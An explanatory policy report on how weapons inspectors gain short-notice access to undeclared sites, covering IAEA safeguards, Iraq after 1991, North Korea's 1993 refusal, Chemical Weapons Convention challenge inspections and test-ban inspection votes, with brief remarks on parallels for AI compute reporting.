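# Snap inspection powers after hidden programmes are discovered, how long they should last, and whether AI compute reporting needs them

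## Why do ordinary inspections miss hidden programmes?

Snap access lets inspectors reach places, records and people at short notice, including places that the inspected party never declared. Ordinary inspections are much narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, mostly visits sites that a government has declared and compares what it finds there with the government's own accounts. The present rules for wider nuclear access stem largely from a failure of this method that was discovered in Iraq in 1991.

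Since 1969 Iraq had belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, twice a year and saw no sign of a weapons programme. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered a far wider search. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), by a former member of the IAEA's Iraq team, reports that the search found nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, work on three methods of enriching uranium towards weapons grade, and documents on weapon design. *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), a Washington Institute policy brief, put the programme's cost at $10–15 billion and its staff at about 20,000. Iraq had declared only one of the thirty sites where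 the IAEA found nuclear activities.

Rich Hooper, a statistician who took part in fifteen of the inspections, recalled that every element of Iraq's weapons programme had begun at Tuwaitha, a declared site. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Tuwaitha had hundreds of buildings, but before the war inspectors could enter only four locations there. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war team, said that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in a newer part of the centre where inspectors had never been. Iraq could also use the four declared locations for other purposes between inspections, which took place only in April and November.

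Yet the inspectors were right about the declared reactor fuel, which was all accounted for. Iraq did start a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from it, but war damage interrupted the work, and *GOV/2816/Add. 1-GC(39)/10/Add. 1*, a later IAEA report on Iraq, records that no fuel under inspection was diverted.

### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq accounted for its fuel correctly, but its declaration as a whole was far from complete.

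Checking that a declaration is correct takes different work from checking that it is complete. To test correctness, an inspector takes the list to the site and weighs, counts or samples what is there. Any discrepancy can be measured as an amount of material unaccounted for. To test completeness, the inspector has to search for things that aren't on the list, and needs a reason to look in a particular place, such as a satellite image, a purchase order, a defector's story or an oddity at a declared plant. A visit that finds nothing settles the matter only for the place visited. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceded to its governing board that no inspection system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

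Undeclared activity can take place at sites that inspectors already visit. Iraq did some of its undeclared work at places inspectors had never been to, and some inside the perimeter of Tuwaitha, which they had been visiting for years.

### Why inspectors kept to the agreed points

The ordinary agreement between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons follows a template from the early 1970s, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. On paper, it covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material the state had reported.

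The working rules are tighter. A routine inspection is a scheduled or random check of declared sites under this ordinary agreement. Inspectors get access "only to the strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance, plus the accounting records. Strategic points are places where inspectors can measure material or watch it with cameras and seals. The twice-yearly visits to Tuwaitha were routine inspections. The agency may make some routine visits without warning, but inspectors can still go only to the agreed points.

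The template also caps inspection effort. For plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is normally 30 × √E person-days of inspection a year. E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. A plant with an E of 400 can receive up to 600 person-days a year. The formula covers only plants that the state has declared, so moving its most sensitive work to a hidden plant would not raise the limit.

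The IAEA had reasons for not searching for hidden programmes, which Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) recount in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. The agency knew that a state might run a secret programme with no link to its declared plants. But it thought that inspectors would find nothing to observe with the methods they had at the time, and that governments would never tolerate inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" looking for one. It also expected states with intelligence services to pass on what they learned.

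These judgements rested on the assumption that a country would keep to the treaty it had signed. A weapons expert from the IAEA's Iraq team told the PNNL interviewers that the whole international community shared this understanding, not just the agency. He had reason to defend his employer, but the template supports his account, since member states negotiated the limits in it. He also admitted that the agency could have made better use of the rights it had, since published sources in the late 1980s already pointed to Iraqi interest in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He thought pursuing those leads would have uncovered only part of the programme.

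The IAEA had one way to go beyond the agreed points, which was to request a special inspection when ordinary information was not enough. The template allows these extra inspections at additional locations, and in 1992 the agency's board confirmed that the locations could be anywhere in the country if the agency had reason to suspect unreported nuclear work. The Washington Institute wrote in 2002 that the agency could inspect only declared sites, but this describes the agency's usual practice more accurately than its rights.

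The agency must first consult the state, and can obtain the extra access only "in agreement with the State". It must also know where it wants to go, and Carlson and colleagues point out that it had no information about Iraq specific enough to name a location. In February 1993 it did have such information about North Korea and asked for a special inspection of two apparent nuclear waste stores, but North Korea refused.

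### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a reform effort planned to take two years. Without any new law, the agency could study everything it knew about a state together instead of plant by plant, ask for the designs of new facilities earlier, take environmental samples at declared sites, and make more unannounced visits. The other measures needed new consent from governments because they took inspectors beyond the declared facilities.

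That second part became the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. It is voluntary, and the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that it can only supplement a state's existing agreement. A state that accepts it declares far more, including parts of its nuclear industry that handle no nuclear material.

The state also grants complementary access, which is short-notice access to further locations under the protocol. Iran, for example, was applying the protocol provisionally in 2019 and 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, inspectors took environmental samples at three sites there in those years. The samples indicated that nuclear material and contaminated equipment had been present, left over from work that Iran abandoned in the early 2000s.

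Complementary access is still much narrower than a free search. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives two grounds for it, depending on the type of site: to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. The protocol's text, reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, bars the agency from checking the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose which places to visit. The weapons expert in the earlier PNNL interviews worried about press reports that described the protocol as allowing access "anytime, anywhere", a power he thought no state would grant unless forced, for instance by ceasefire terms.

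Some states have no Additional Protocol, the agreement designed to help inspectors find hidden programmes. In 2020 Carlson and colleagues counted 136 states with a protocol in force. Of the 63 states that had both nuclear facilities and a full NPT-type agreement, 54 had one. Where a state has no protocol, the IAEA does not conclude that all its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A protocol requires the state's consent, so a state with a hidden programme can refuse to sign one.

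### Challenge inspections, managed access and snap access

Under other treaties, one government's suspicion of another can lead to an inspection. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. For example, a government that suspected a neighbour's pesticide factory of making nerve agent could demand that international inspectors visit it.

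Any power to enter undeclared places worries people who have legitimate secrets. The usual answer is managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The United States has accepted an Additional Protocol, and BIS, a Commerce Department bureau, handles visits to many American companies. Under its rules for managed access, the site identifies any export-controlled technology and national security information on its premises before the inspectors arrive, with help from a government advance team if there is time.

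Complementary access and challenge inspections are two ways to get snap access by treaty. The Security Council imposed a much stronger version on Iraq. In the summer of 1991, an IAEA team used it to arrive without notice at a military camp, where it photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment out of a back exit.

### The right to enter, entry, and finding something

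Inspectors with a legal right to enter a site can still be kept out. A few days before that encounter, guards at another Iraqi military camp kept the same team out for three days, even though a binding UN resolution backed the inspection. By the time the team got in, Thorne reports, the equipment was gone. A milder form of the problem can arise under friendly governments. If an American site refuses complementary access, BIS rules have the government seek an administrative warrant, because the country's promise to the IAEA does not count as the owner's consent.

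Inspectors can also visit by invitation, without a right of access, but such visits have their own weakness. In 1991 Iran invited the IAEA to visit any location in the country, and the agency had made four such visits by the end of 2002. According to the Washington Institute, the two sides agreed on the timing, places and equipment beforehand. The agency chose not to bring satellite positioning devices, to avoid creating mistrust, so it could not be sure that Iran had taken the inspectors to the places they had requested. Iran later presented the lack of findings as evidence that it had done nothing wrong.

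Inspectors can also learn very little from a site even with full access. The first post-war team at Tuwaitha could examine every part of it, but Iraq had already removed equipment from the wrecked buildings, burned records, and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. The team's photographs of a second site, Tarmiya, proved more useful, but only after veterans of the American wartime bomb project recognised the buildings in them.

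Iran is a recent parallel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) lists false explanations, sanitised sites and relocated equipment, and adds that Iran had obtained questions inspectors were planning to ask. Cleaning up has limits, though, since samples from the three Iranian sites still gave results more than fifteen years after the work there stopped.

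### What justifies exceptional access, and what should end it?

If ordinary rights cannot settle whether a declaration is complete, somebody has to decide when inspectors may have exceptional access. Blix told the IAEA's board in 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blind, which suggests waiting for specific evidence. But Iraq's main enrichment method used giant electromagnets that the country built almost entirely from its own resources, and hardly anyone outside the programme seems to have known about the method before the war. Requiring strong evidence protects this kind of programme, while accepting weak evidence lets a suspicious or merely hostile government send inspectors wherever it likes.

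An end rule is the date, condition or decision that ends exceptional access. Choosing one is hard because of the problem of completeness. Inspectors may never be able to prove that nothing remains, so access that depends on such proof could last for ever, but a patient state can wait for a fixed date to pass.

Compute reporting has the same gap. It requires AI developers to tell an authority about large training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) or large collections of AI chips. The authority can check a reported run against the developer's records, but it has no report to check if the developer doesn't declare a run, whether the data centre is known or hidden.

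## Who can order a short-notice inspection, and on what evidence?

Four treaty procedures let international inspectors go to places that a state has not offered to show them. The IAEA has two, special inspections and, under the Additional Protocol, complementary access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for on-site inspections when a member suspects a test, but it is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not.

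| | IAEA special inspection | Complementary access | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The state's information is not adequate for the agency to do its job, or the state reports an unusual event | The agency wants to rule out undeclared work at a declared site, or has a question about the declaration | One member's concern about a possible breach at any place | One member's concern about a possible nuclear explosion, with technical data |
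| **Who decides** | The agency asks and the state agrees; the IAEA board steps in if they differ | The agency | The requesting member, unless the Executive Council stops it | The Executive Council |
| **Vote** | None to ask; a majority of the board to declare access urgent | None | None to start; 31 of 41 members to stop it | 30 of 51 members to start; 26 to stop it after the first report |
| **Notice** | No fixed period; follows consultation | 24 hours; two hours or less for some places on declared sites | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry | 24 hours before arrival, though the state learns of the request within six hours of its filing |
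| **On site** | Check records, measure material, use cameras and seals | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors; at undeclared places, samples come first | Watch the exits, take samples, enter buildings under managed access | Survey up to 1,000 square kilometres; drill if the council agrees |
| **Longest visit** | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but normally in working hours | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 60 days, plus up to 70 more |

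### Requesting a special inspection

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for ordinary safeguards agreements and sets the rules for special inspections. The agency can request one to check a "special report", which a state must send if it may have lost nuclear material. It can also request one if it considers that the state's explanations and the results of routine visits don't give it enough information. The template sets no standard of proof for that judgment, and the agency's director general can make the request without a vote.

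The difficulty comes afterwards. The agency has to consult the state straight away, and its notice of arrival normally forms part of that consultation, so the state knows which place is under suspicion before any inspector sets out. If the state disagrees, it can take the matter to the agency's board, and either side can then go to arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose a third, so two months can pass before the tribunal even exists. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later put a 24-day limit on disputes over access.)

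The board can avoid this delay by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to grant it at once, whatever stage the arbitration has reached. Under the agency's statute, this decision needs only a simple majority of the members voting. If the state still refuses, the board can find that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration, but none of these steps can force it to let inspectors in.

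### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it sent the IAEA its first declaration, which covered a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre north of the capital, and a large building that North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory. Inspectors recognised the building as a plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material that forms in reactor fuel. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It reported obtaining about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs.

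Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium. Extracting the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the extraction took place. The samples gave several ages, which pointed to extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991 instead of a single run. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste that should have come from the same run. North Korea must therefore have made more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

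The missing waste could have settled that question, because waste from extraction shows how much fuel the plant processed. American satellite photographs suggested that it might be stored at an older site, which North Korea had covered with earth and trees, or in a two-storey building near the plant. Photographs from different dates showed trenches running towards the building, and then earth piled up until only the upper storey was visible. Inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw a single-storey structure under military control.

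On 9 February 1993, after weeks of fruitless talks, Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. Blix took the dispute to the board, and on 22 February its members saw the satellite photographs in a closed session. Three days later the board declared access essential and urgent, and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and accused the agency of acting on intelligence from an enemy state.

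North Korea's planned withdrawal from the NPT threatened the basis for inspection, because the IAEA's template keeps an inspection agreement in force only while the state remains a member of the treaty. Members can withdraw on three months' notice. On 1 April the IAEA's board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, that North Korea had broken its agreement. This was a non-compliance finding, a formal decision by an inspection body's governing board that a state has violated its obligations. In May the Security Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never took place.

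The formal procedure took only 51 days from Blix's request to the non-compliance finding. The agency had physical evidence from its own samples, two precise locations and the support of a large majority of its board. The agency failed because North Korea judged that it could bear the consequences of refusing, and stronger evidence would not have changed that judgement.

### Romania invites inspectors

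Romania used the same procedure in 1992 with almost no dispute. The government that followed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection of work his regime had hidden. The agency confirmed that scientists had extracted about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only, and Romania faced no penalty.

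Romania's new government had every reason to cooperate, since the blame fell on its predecessor and the quantity was tiny. It also told inspectors where to look, so the case is poor evidence that special inspections can uncover a hidden programme. The case does show that requesting an inspection need not amount to an accusation, although after North Korea the procedure became hard to separate from one.

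### Complementary access avoids a formal confrontation

The agency can request complementary access without a board vote or a claim that the state has done anything wrong. It must normally give 24 hours' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the minimum for certain inspections of declared facilities is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the shorter notice applies when inspectors are already visiting the same site for a routine inspection or to check its design. Under this rule, a team at one of the four declared locations at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door the same morning.

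The right is weaker away from declared sites. The agency can name any location in the country, but its inspectors may at first only take environmental samples there, such as swipes from a wall or soil from a yard. If the samples don't resolve the question, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the agency's question. The agency must give its reasons in writing and, unless delay would defeat the purpose, let the state explain itself first. The protocol gives inspectors no general right to question staff or search their files at these locations.

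Samples can still reveal a lot, as they did at the three Iranian sites, but they work best for activities that shed radioactive particles. Engineers designing a bomb on office computers may leave nothing for a swipe to pick up.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state decides whether to order an inspection. *Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, establishes this right and obliges the accused state to allow the visit. A separate annex on the same site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable and gives detailed rules on managed access, to protect secrets unrelated to the accusation.

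The United States had proposed a far-reaching right of this kind in 1984, with no possibility of refusal. By 1991 it wanted more protection for its military secrets. Managed access was the compromise, and Britain had helped to develop it by holding practice inspections at its own military sites.

No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a government suspects a neighbour's pesticide factory of making nerve agent. The neighbour has never declared the factory, which shares a fenced site with a firm that builds missile electronics. The neighbour has a legitimate reason to hide the missile work, but it may also be hiding nerve agent production.

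The accusing government sends its request to the convention's Executive Council and the director-general of its inspection body. The government must explain its concern and name the country, but can hold back the exact location until shortly before the team travels. The accused country must be told the location at least 12 hours before inspectors land. No citizen of either country may serve on the team, although the accusing government may ask to send an observer.

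After landing, the inspectors still have to reach the site and get inside:

- **Within 12 hours**, the accused state must start recording vehicles that leave the site.
- **Within 24 hours**, it must accept the boundary in the request or propose another that encloses the whole of the requested area.
- **Within 36 hours**, it must bring the team to the boundary. The inspectors can use positioning equipment to check that they are in the right place, which the IAEA's visitors to Iran in the 1990s chose not to do.
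- **Within 108 hours**, it must let them in, even if the two sides have spent three days arguing over the boundary.

While the inspectors wait outside, they can photograph traffic, examine departing lorries and take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide. They cannot search people or private cars leaving the site.

Before the inspectors enter, site officials brief them on the layout and point out the areas they consider sensitive. The missile firm can clear papers from its offices, log off its computers and cover its equipment. In the chemical plant, the state can insist that the inspectors' instruments show only whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial pesticide. If the inspectors ask what is under a cover in the missile hall, the state might lift one corner, or let a single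 inspector look in from the doorway. The state can keep some things covered, but it must make every reasonable effort to prove that they have nothing to do with the accusation.

The state can also ask the team to choose a limited number of buildings at random. Suppose the site has 40 identical bunkers and the inspectors may open ten. If only one bunker holds nerve agent, they have a 25 per cent chance of opening it. If four do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70 per cent. Random choice is therefore much more likely to detect a large stockpile than a few hidden containers.

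The inspectors have 84 hours on site unless the state grants more. Their report must cover what they found and how much access they received, including any access they were refused.

The weakest part of this arrangement comes before the inspectors reach the site. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a full day can pass between the warning and the first record of what leaves the factory. For up to another 24 hours, officials of the accused state may be the only people keeping that record. Inspectors might not get inside until five days after the warning. Removing a large production line in that time without leaving traces would be hard, but documents and small quantities of a chemical could leave in a private car at any point.

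Managed access in the other treaties follows the same logic. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lets the accused state supply its own camera operator and withhold pictures of unrelated sensitive places.

### Votes to start and votes to stop

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31, decide within 12 hours that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote. Preparations continue while the council deliberates.

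The test-ban treaty has the opposite default. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, which has 96 hours to decide (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). If the request falls short, preparations stop and it lapses. The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise between a bare majority of 26 and the two-thirds majority that China wanted. Six world regions share the council seats, and the three with the most seats hold 29, so a request needs votes from at least four regions.

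Suppose about 40 per cent of members on each council want an inspection, 30 per cent oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical council's inspection would go ahead, because only 12 members would vote to stop it and 31 votes are needed. The test-ban council's inspection would not, because it needs 30 votes to begin and would get only 20.

Many governments would rather abstain than take sides between an accuser and the accused, particularly if they trade with one and depend on the other for protection. Their abstentions help an inspection go ahead under the chemical convention but help block one under the test-ban treaty. To stop an inspection, an accused state needs only 22 members to withhold their support under the test-ban treaty, but must persuade 31 to vote against it under the chemical convention.

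The voting rule also changes how much evidence an accuser has to reveal. Under the chemical rule, the accuser can file a credible request and let the inspectors test it. Under the test-ban rule, the accuser has to persuade 30 governments within four days. It must hand over all the data behind its request, and the accused state can give its own explanation before the vote.

There are good arguments for requiring a vote before an inspection can begin. An inspection can expose secrets and embarrass an innocent government, and a rule that allows almost every request is easy to abuse. The chemical convention deals with abuse mainly after the inspection, when its council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request one and can consider making it pay some of the costs. The test-ban council can impose stiffer penalties, including suspending the accuser's right to request inspections or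 to sit on the council.

Delay also does less harm to a test-ban inspection, because the cavity left by an underground explosion can't be removed and radioactive gases may seep to the surface for weeks. The team must arrive within six days of the request and begin work within three more. Some evidence still weakens in that time, since aftershocks fade and xenon-133, one of the gases that inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The search area is also far larger than a factory. It may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the protocol.

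Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the team sends a progress report within 25 days, and work continues unless 26 council members vote to end it. An inspection that needed 30 votes to begin can therefore continue even if only a minority of the council still supports it. The council must approve, by majority vote, any extension beyond 60 days and any drilling, the most intrusive technique.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

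Members of the chemical convention have accused one another of breaches since it took effect in 1997. The United States has voiced suspicions about several countries, and Cuba has made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these disputes led to a challenge inspection, so the absence of requests can't simply mean that members trust each other.

The voting rule is an unlikely cause, since it strongly favours the accuser. The risk of finding nothing is a more convincing one. An accuser that sends inspectors to the wrong building, or to the right building after a clean-up, comes close to officially clearing its opponent. It may also reveal how it gathers intelligence. A government that wants to avoid these risks can ask for an explanation in private, or have the council demand one within ten days. A state that makes the first challenge may also expect a counter-challenge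 at one of its own military sites.

Members had an obvious occasion to use the power in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later, on 14 April. The voting rule would have helped them, because Syria and its ally Russia would have needed 31 votes to stop the inspection. On paper, inspectors could also have entered within that week, because the timetable allows up to five days between warning and entry, but only if a team had been ready to leave almost at once.

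The argument is weaker about what the inspection would have achieved. Syria would have had to cooperate in the middle of a war. An ordinary fact-finding team from the same inspection body arrived in Damascus on the day of the strikes and took another week to reach the first site in Douma. The bombing was also meant to punish Syria and deter further attacks, which an inspection cannot do. Even so, a request would have had little downside, and a refusal would have put Syria in open breach of a specific duty.

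Challenge inspections were supposed to be an available tool for settling doubts, but each year without a request makes it harder for a government to ask for one. A request now would be a dramatic gesture, and it would rely on a procedure that has never been used.

### Should a government's own intelligence be enough?

All four procedures depend on someone judging that a site should be inspected. An automatic trigger, such as a set level of electricity use at an undeclared AI data centre, would remove much of that judgement, but no such signal exists for most hidden weapons work. In practice, the lead often comes from a government with satellites and spies.

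The test-ban treaty depends least on such help, because its members planned a worldwide monitoring network. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) describes the network's detectors, which pick up seismic waves, radioactive particles, and sound in the air and the oceans. An inspection request can cite data from this network, a member's own technical intelligence, or both.

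Negotiators fought over that second source. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states objected that the countries with the most national intelligence would use it in a discriminatory way. The final text allows such information only if it is technical and the state obtained it in line with international law. A satellite image qualifies, but the wording appears to exclude a defector's account. The chemical convention does not restrict evidence in this way. It requires "all appropriate information" behind the concern, which can include what a defector said.

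The objection about unequal power is serious because countries with advanced satellites can choose which suspicions to raise, and are unlikely to volunteer pictures of their friends' secret plants. A body that relies on these countries may apply the rules correctly in each case and still inspect only one side's enemies. Intelligence can also be wrong. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, foreign governments gave UN inspectors leads that turned up no weapons of mass destruction.

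But excluding intelligence would protect the best-hidden programmes. The IAEA's samples from Yongbyon proved that North Korea's account was false, but didn't show where the missing waste was. The photographs showed two suspicious sites, but could not prove that either held waste. The agency needed both kinds of evidence to make its request. Because its inspectors had collected the samples in North Korea, it could also answer the charge that it was just repeating American claims.

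This kind of independent support may not always be available, which is a reason not to require it every time. Inspectors could take the samples in North Korea because it had already let them into the plant. If a state builds everything at undeclared sites, inspectors have no declared plant to sample, and a foreign government's tip may be the only evidence.

A better test is to require stronger evidence for more intrusive inspections. A single credible image could justify swabbing the walls of one warehouse, where a mistake would inconvenience the owner for a day. Weeks of searching military bases should require evidence from more than one source, including something the inspectors have checked themselves. In either case, inspectors should use the intelligence only to decide where to look. They need their own samples and records before they conclude that a state has cheated.

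## How did inspectors gain access to any site in Iraq?

Inspectors' access in Iraq began as a condition of a ceasefire. On 3 April 1991, five weeks after the Gulf War ended, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* by 12 votes to one, with two abstentions. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures against threats to peace. The ceasefire became formal only when Iraq accepted the terms, three days after the vote.

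Iraq had 15 days to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work, and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear sites. Both could visit the places Iraq declared and "any additional locations" UNSCOM chose.

Iraq then agreed, in an exchange of letters in May, that inspectors could designate "any site whatsoever", interview people, copy any record and take samples out of the country. The United Nations (1991) printed the letters in its legal yearbook.

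The Council extended these rights in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, *Resolution 715 (1991)*, *UN Resolution 1284* of 1999 and *Resolution 1441 (2002)*.

| | Sites | People and records | Aircraft | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **687 and the letters, April–May 1991** | Declared sites and any others UNSCOM chose | Interviews; copies of any record | Photographs from the air | No minimum period |
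| **707, August 1991** | All areas, facilities and vehicles; Iraq may not move or hide banned items | Full disclosure of all weapons programmes | Inspectors' own planes and helicopters, anywhere in Iraq | Access must be immediate |
| **715, October 1991** | Long-term monitoring of civilian sites that could support weapons work | Regular declarations; reports of relevant imports | UNSCOM keeps choosing where to fly | Unannounced visits |
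| **1284, December 1999** | The same access for a new inspection body | Interviews with anyone under the government's authority | No major change | No major change |
| **1441, November 2002** | Presidential sites on equal terms; a freeze on movement around any site | Private interviews, inside or outside Iraq; names of all weapons staff | Unmanned aircraft as well | For undeclared sites, on arrival |

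### The confrontations of 1991

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes Iraq's first nuclear declaration as a few paragraphs long and limited to activities that the IAEA had inspected before the war. Robert Kelley, an American weapons specialist who became a deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, writes that inspectors found undeclared nuclear material almost as soon as they started. After Iraqi guards obstructed them at military camps that summer, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 707.

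On 6 September, within weeks of the new rules, Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use helicopters. Later that month, IAEA inspectors found a large collection of papers on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraqi officials confiscated some of them, and the inspectors refused to hand over a second set. Iraq would not let them leave with the papers, so they spent four days in the car park.

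The May letters had already given inspectors the right to copy and keep records. The dispute was over who decided which records were relevant, and on 24 September the Council's president declared UNSCOM the sole judge. Iraq released the team and the documents after a further warning that Council members might enforce the demand.

Iraq had just lost a war to several of those members, so it had reason to take the warning seriously. Sanctions added slower pressure. Under Resolution 687, Iraq could not export oil freely until the Council agreed that its disarmament was complete. Iraq was also liable for the cost of the inspections.

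Threats of force could get inspectors into a site, but by then Iraq had had time to remove evidence. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team out of its agriculture ministry, where UNSCOM expected to find weapons archives. Inspectors entered about three weeks later, again after Council members had threatened force. They found nothing relevant and could no longer tell whether the archives had ever been there.

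Both sides had expected a short investigation. Kelley recalls that UNSCOM thought it might take as little as 90 days, and that Iraq hoped to resume its banned programmes afterwards. Inspectors feared that their mandate would end too soon, so they hurried to destroy equipment and did not study it properly first. They smashed carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors, for example, and lost the chance to trace how Iraq's designs had developed.

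### A monitoring plan without an end date

Resolution 687 also called for ongoing monitoring, which means long-term checks that nobody is restarting a dismantled programme. The UN Security Council approved detailed plans for this in Resolution 715. It asked for progress reports at least every six months, but set no date or condition for ending the monitoring.

Iraq's representative told the UN Security Council that the plan was "a new type of occupation" and left his country hostage to one or two states with a veto. Iraq called the plan unlawful and did not accept it until November 1993.

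The system concentrated on equipment with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, for instance, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Monitoring of a factory that owned one would go roughly like this:

1. Iraq declares the factory and its equipment, and updates the declaration twice a year.
2. Inspectors make a baseline visit to record what is there and what the factory does.
3. They tag important machines, install cameras or other sensors, and write a protocol for future visits.
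4. They return without warning and compare the factory with their earlier findings.

The United Nations (1994) acknowledged that the system would work best, and intrude least, if Iraq's declarations were complete. Since Iraq had already submitted false declarations, UNSCOM also needed information from outside the country. The United Nations (1995) set out a mechanism for tracking sales to Iraq, and the Security Council approved it in March 1996. Exporting countries had to report sales of relevant equipment and Iraq had to report its purchases, so an undeclared fermenter might appear in a supplier's paperwork.

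Iraq cooperated with much of this work, but complained in its own account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, that UNSCOM included many sites without a satisfactory technical reason. Including some of these sites was hard to avoid, because a system designed to detect military use of civilian equipment has to cover many purely civilian factories.

### Special rules for sensitive and presidential sites

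The monitoring plan did not settle how inspectors should enter the sites Iraq most wanted to protect. In 1996 Iraq repeatedly turned inspectors away from military and security sites. A deal in June ended the crisis, and Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* (1996) reported that the deal gave inspectors access to all sites. In return, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty and security concerns.

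Under the working rules that accompanied the deal, inspectors had to wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive before they could enter a site that Iraq called sensitive. At first, only four of them could go in. This was a form of managed access, but Iraq decided which sites were sensitive, often when the team was already at the gate. The wait gave staff inside time to remove or burn papers.

Iraq continued to refuse inspectors access. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists two resolutions from 1997 that condemned Iraq for denying access, and a third, from November of that year, that restricted Iraqi officials' travel. By then Iraq had also demanded that American inspectors leave the country.

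The next dispute was over eight presidential compounds, which included palaces and many other buildings. In February 1998, as American and British forces prepared to bomb Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum of understanding in which Iraq agreed to admit inspectors to the compounds if senior diplomats went with them. The Council endorsed the agreement on 2 March, and within about a month inspectors had toured all eight compounds without finding banned weapons.

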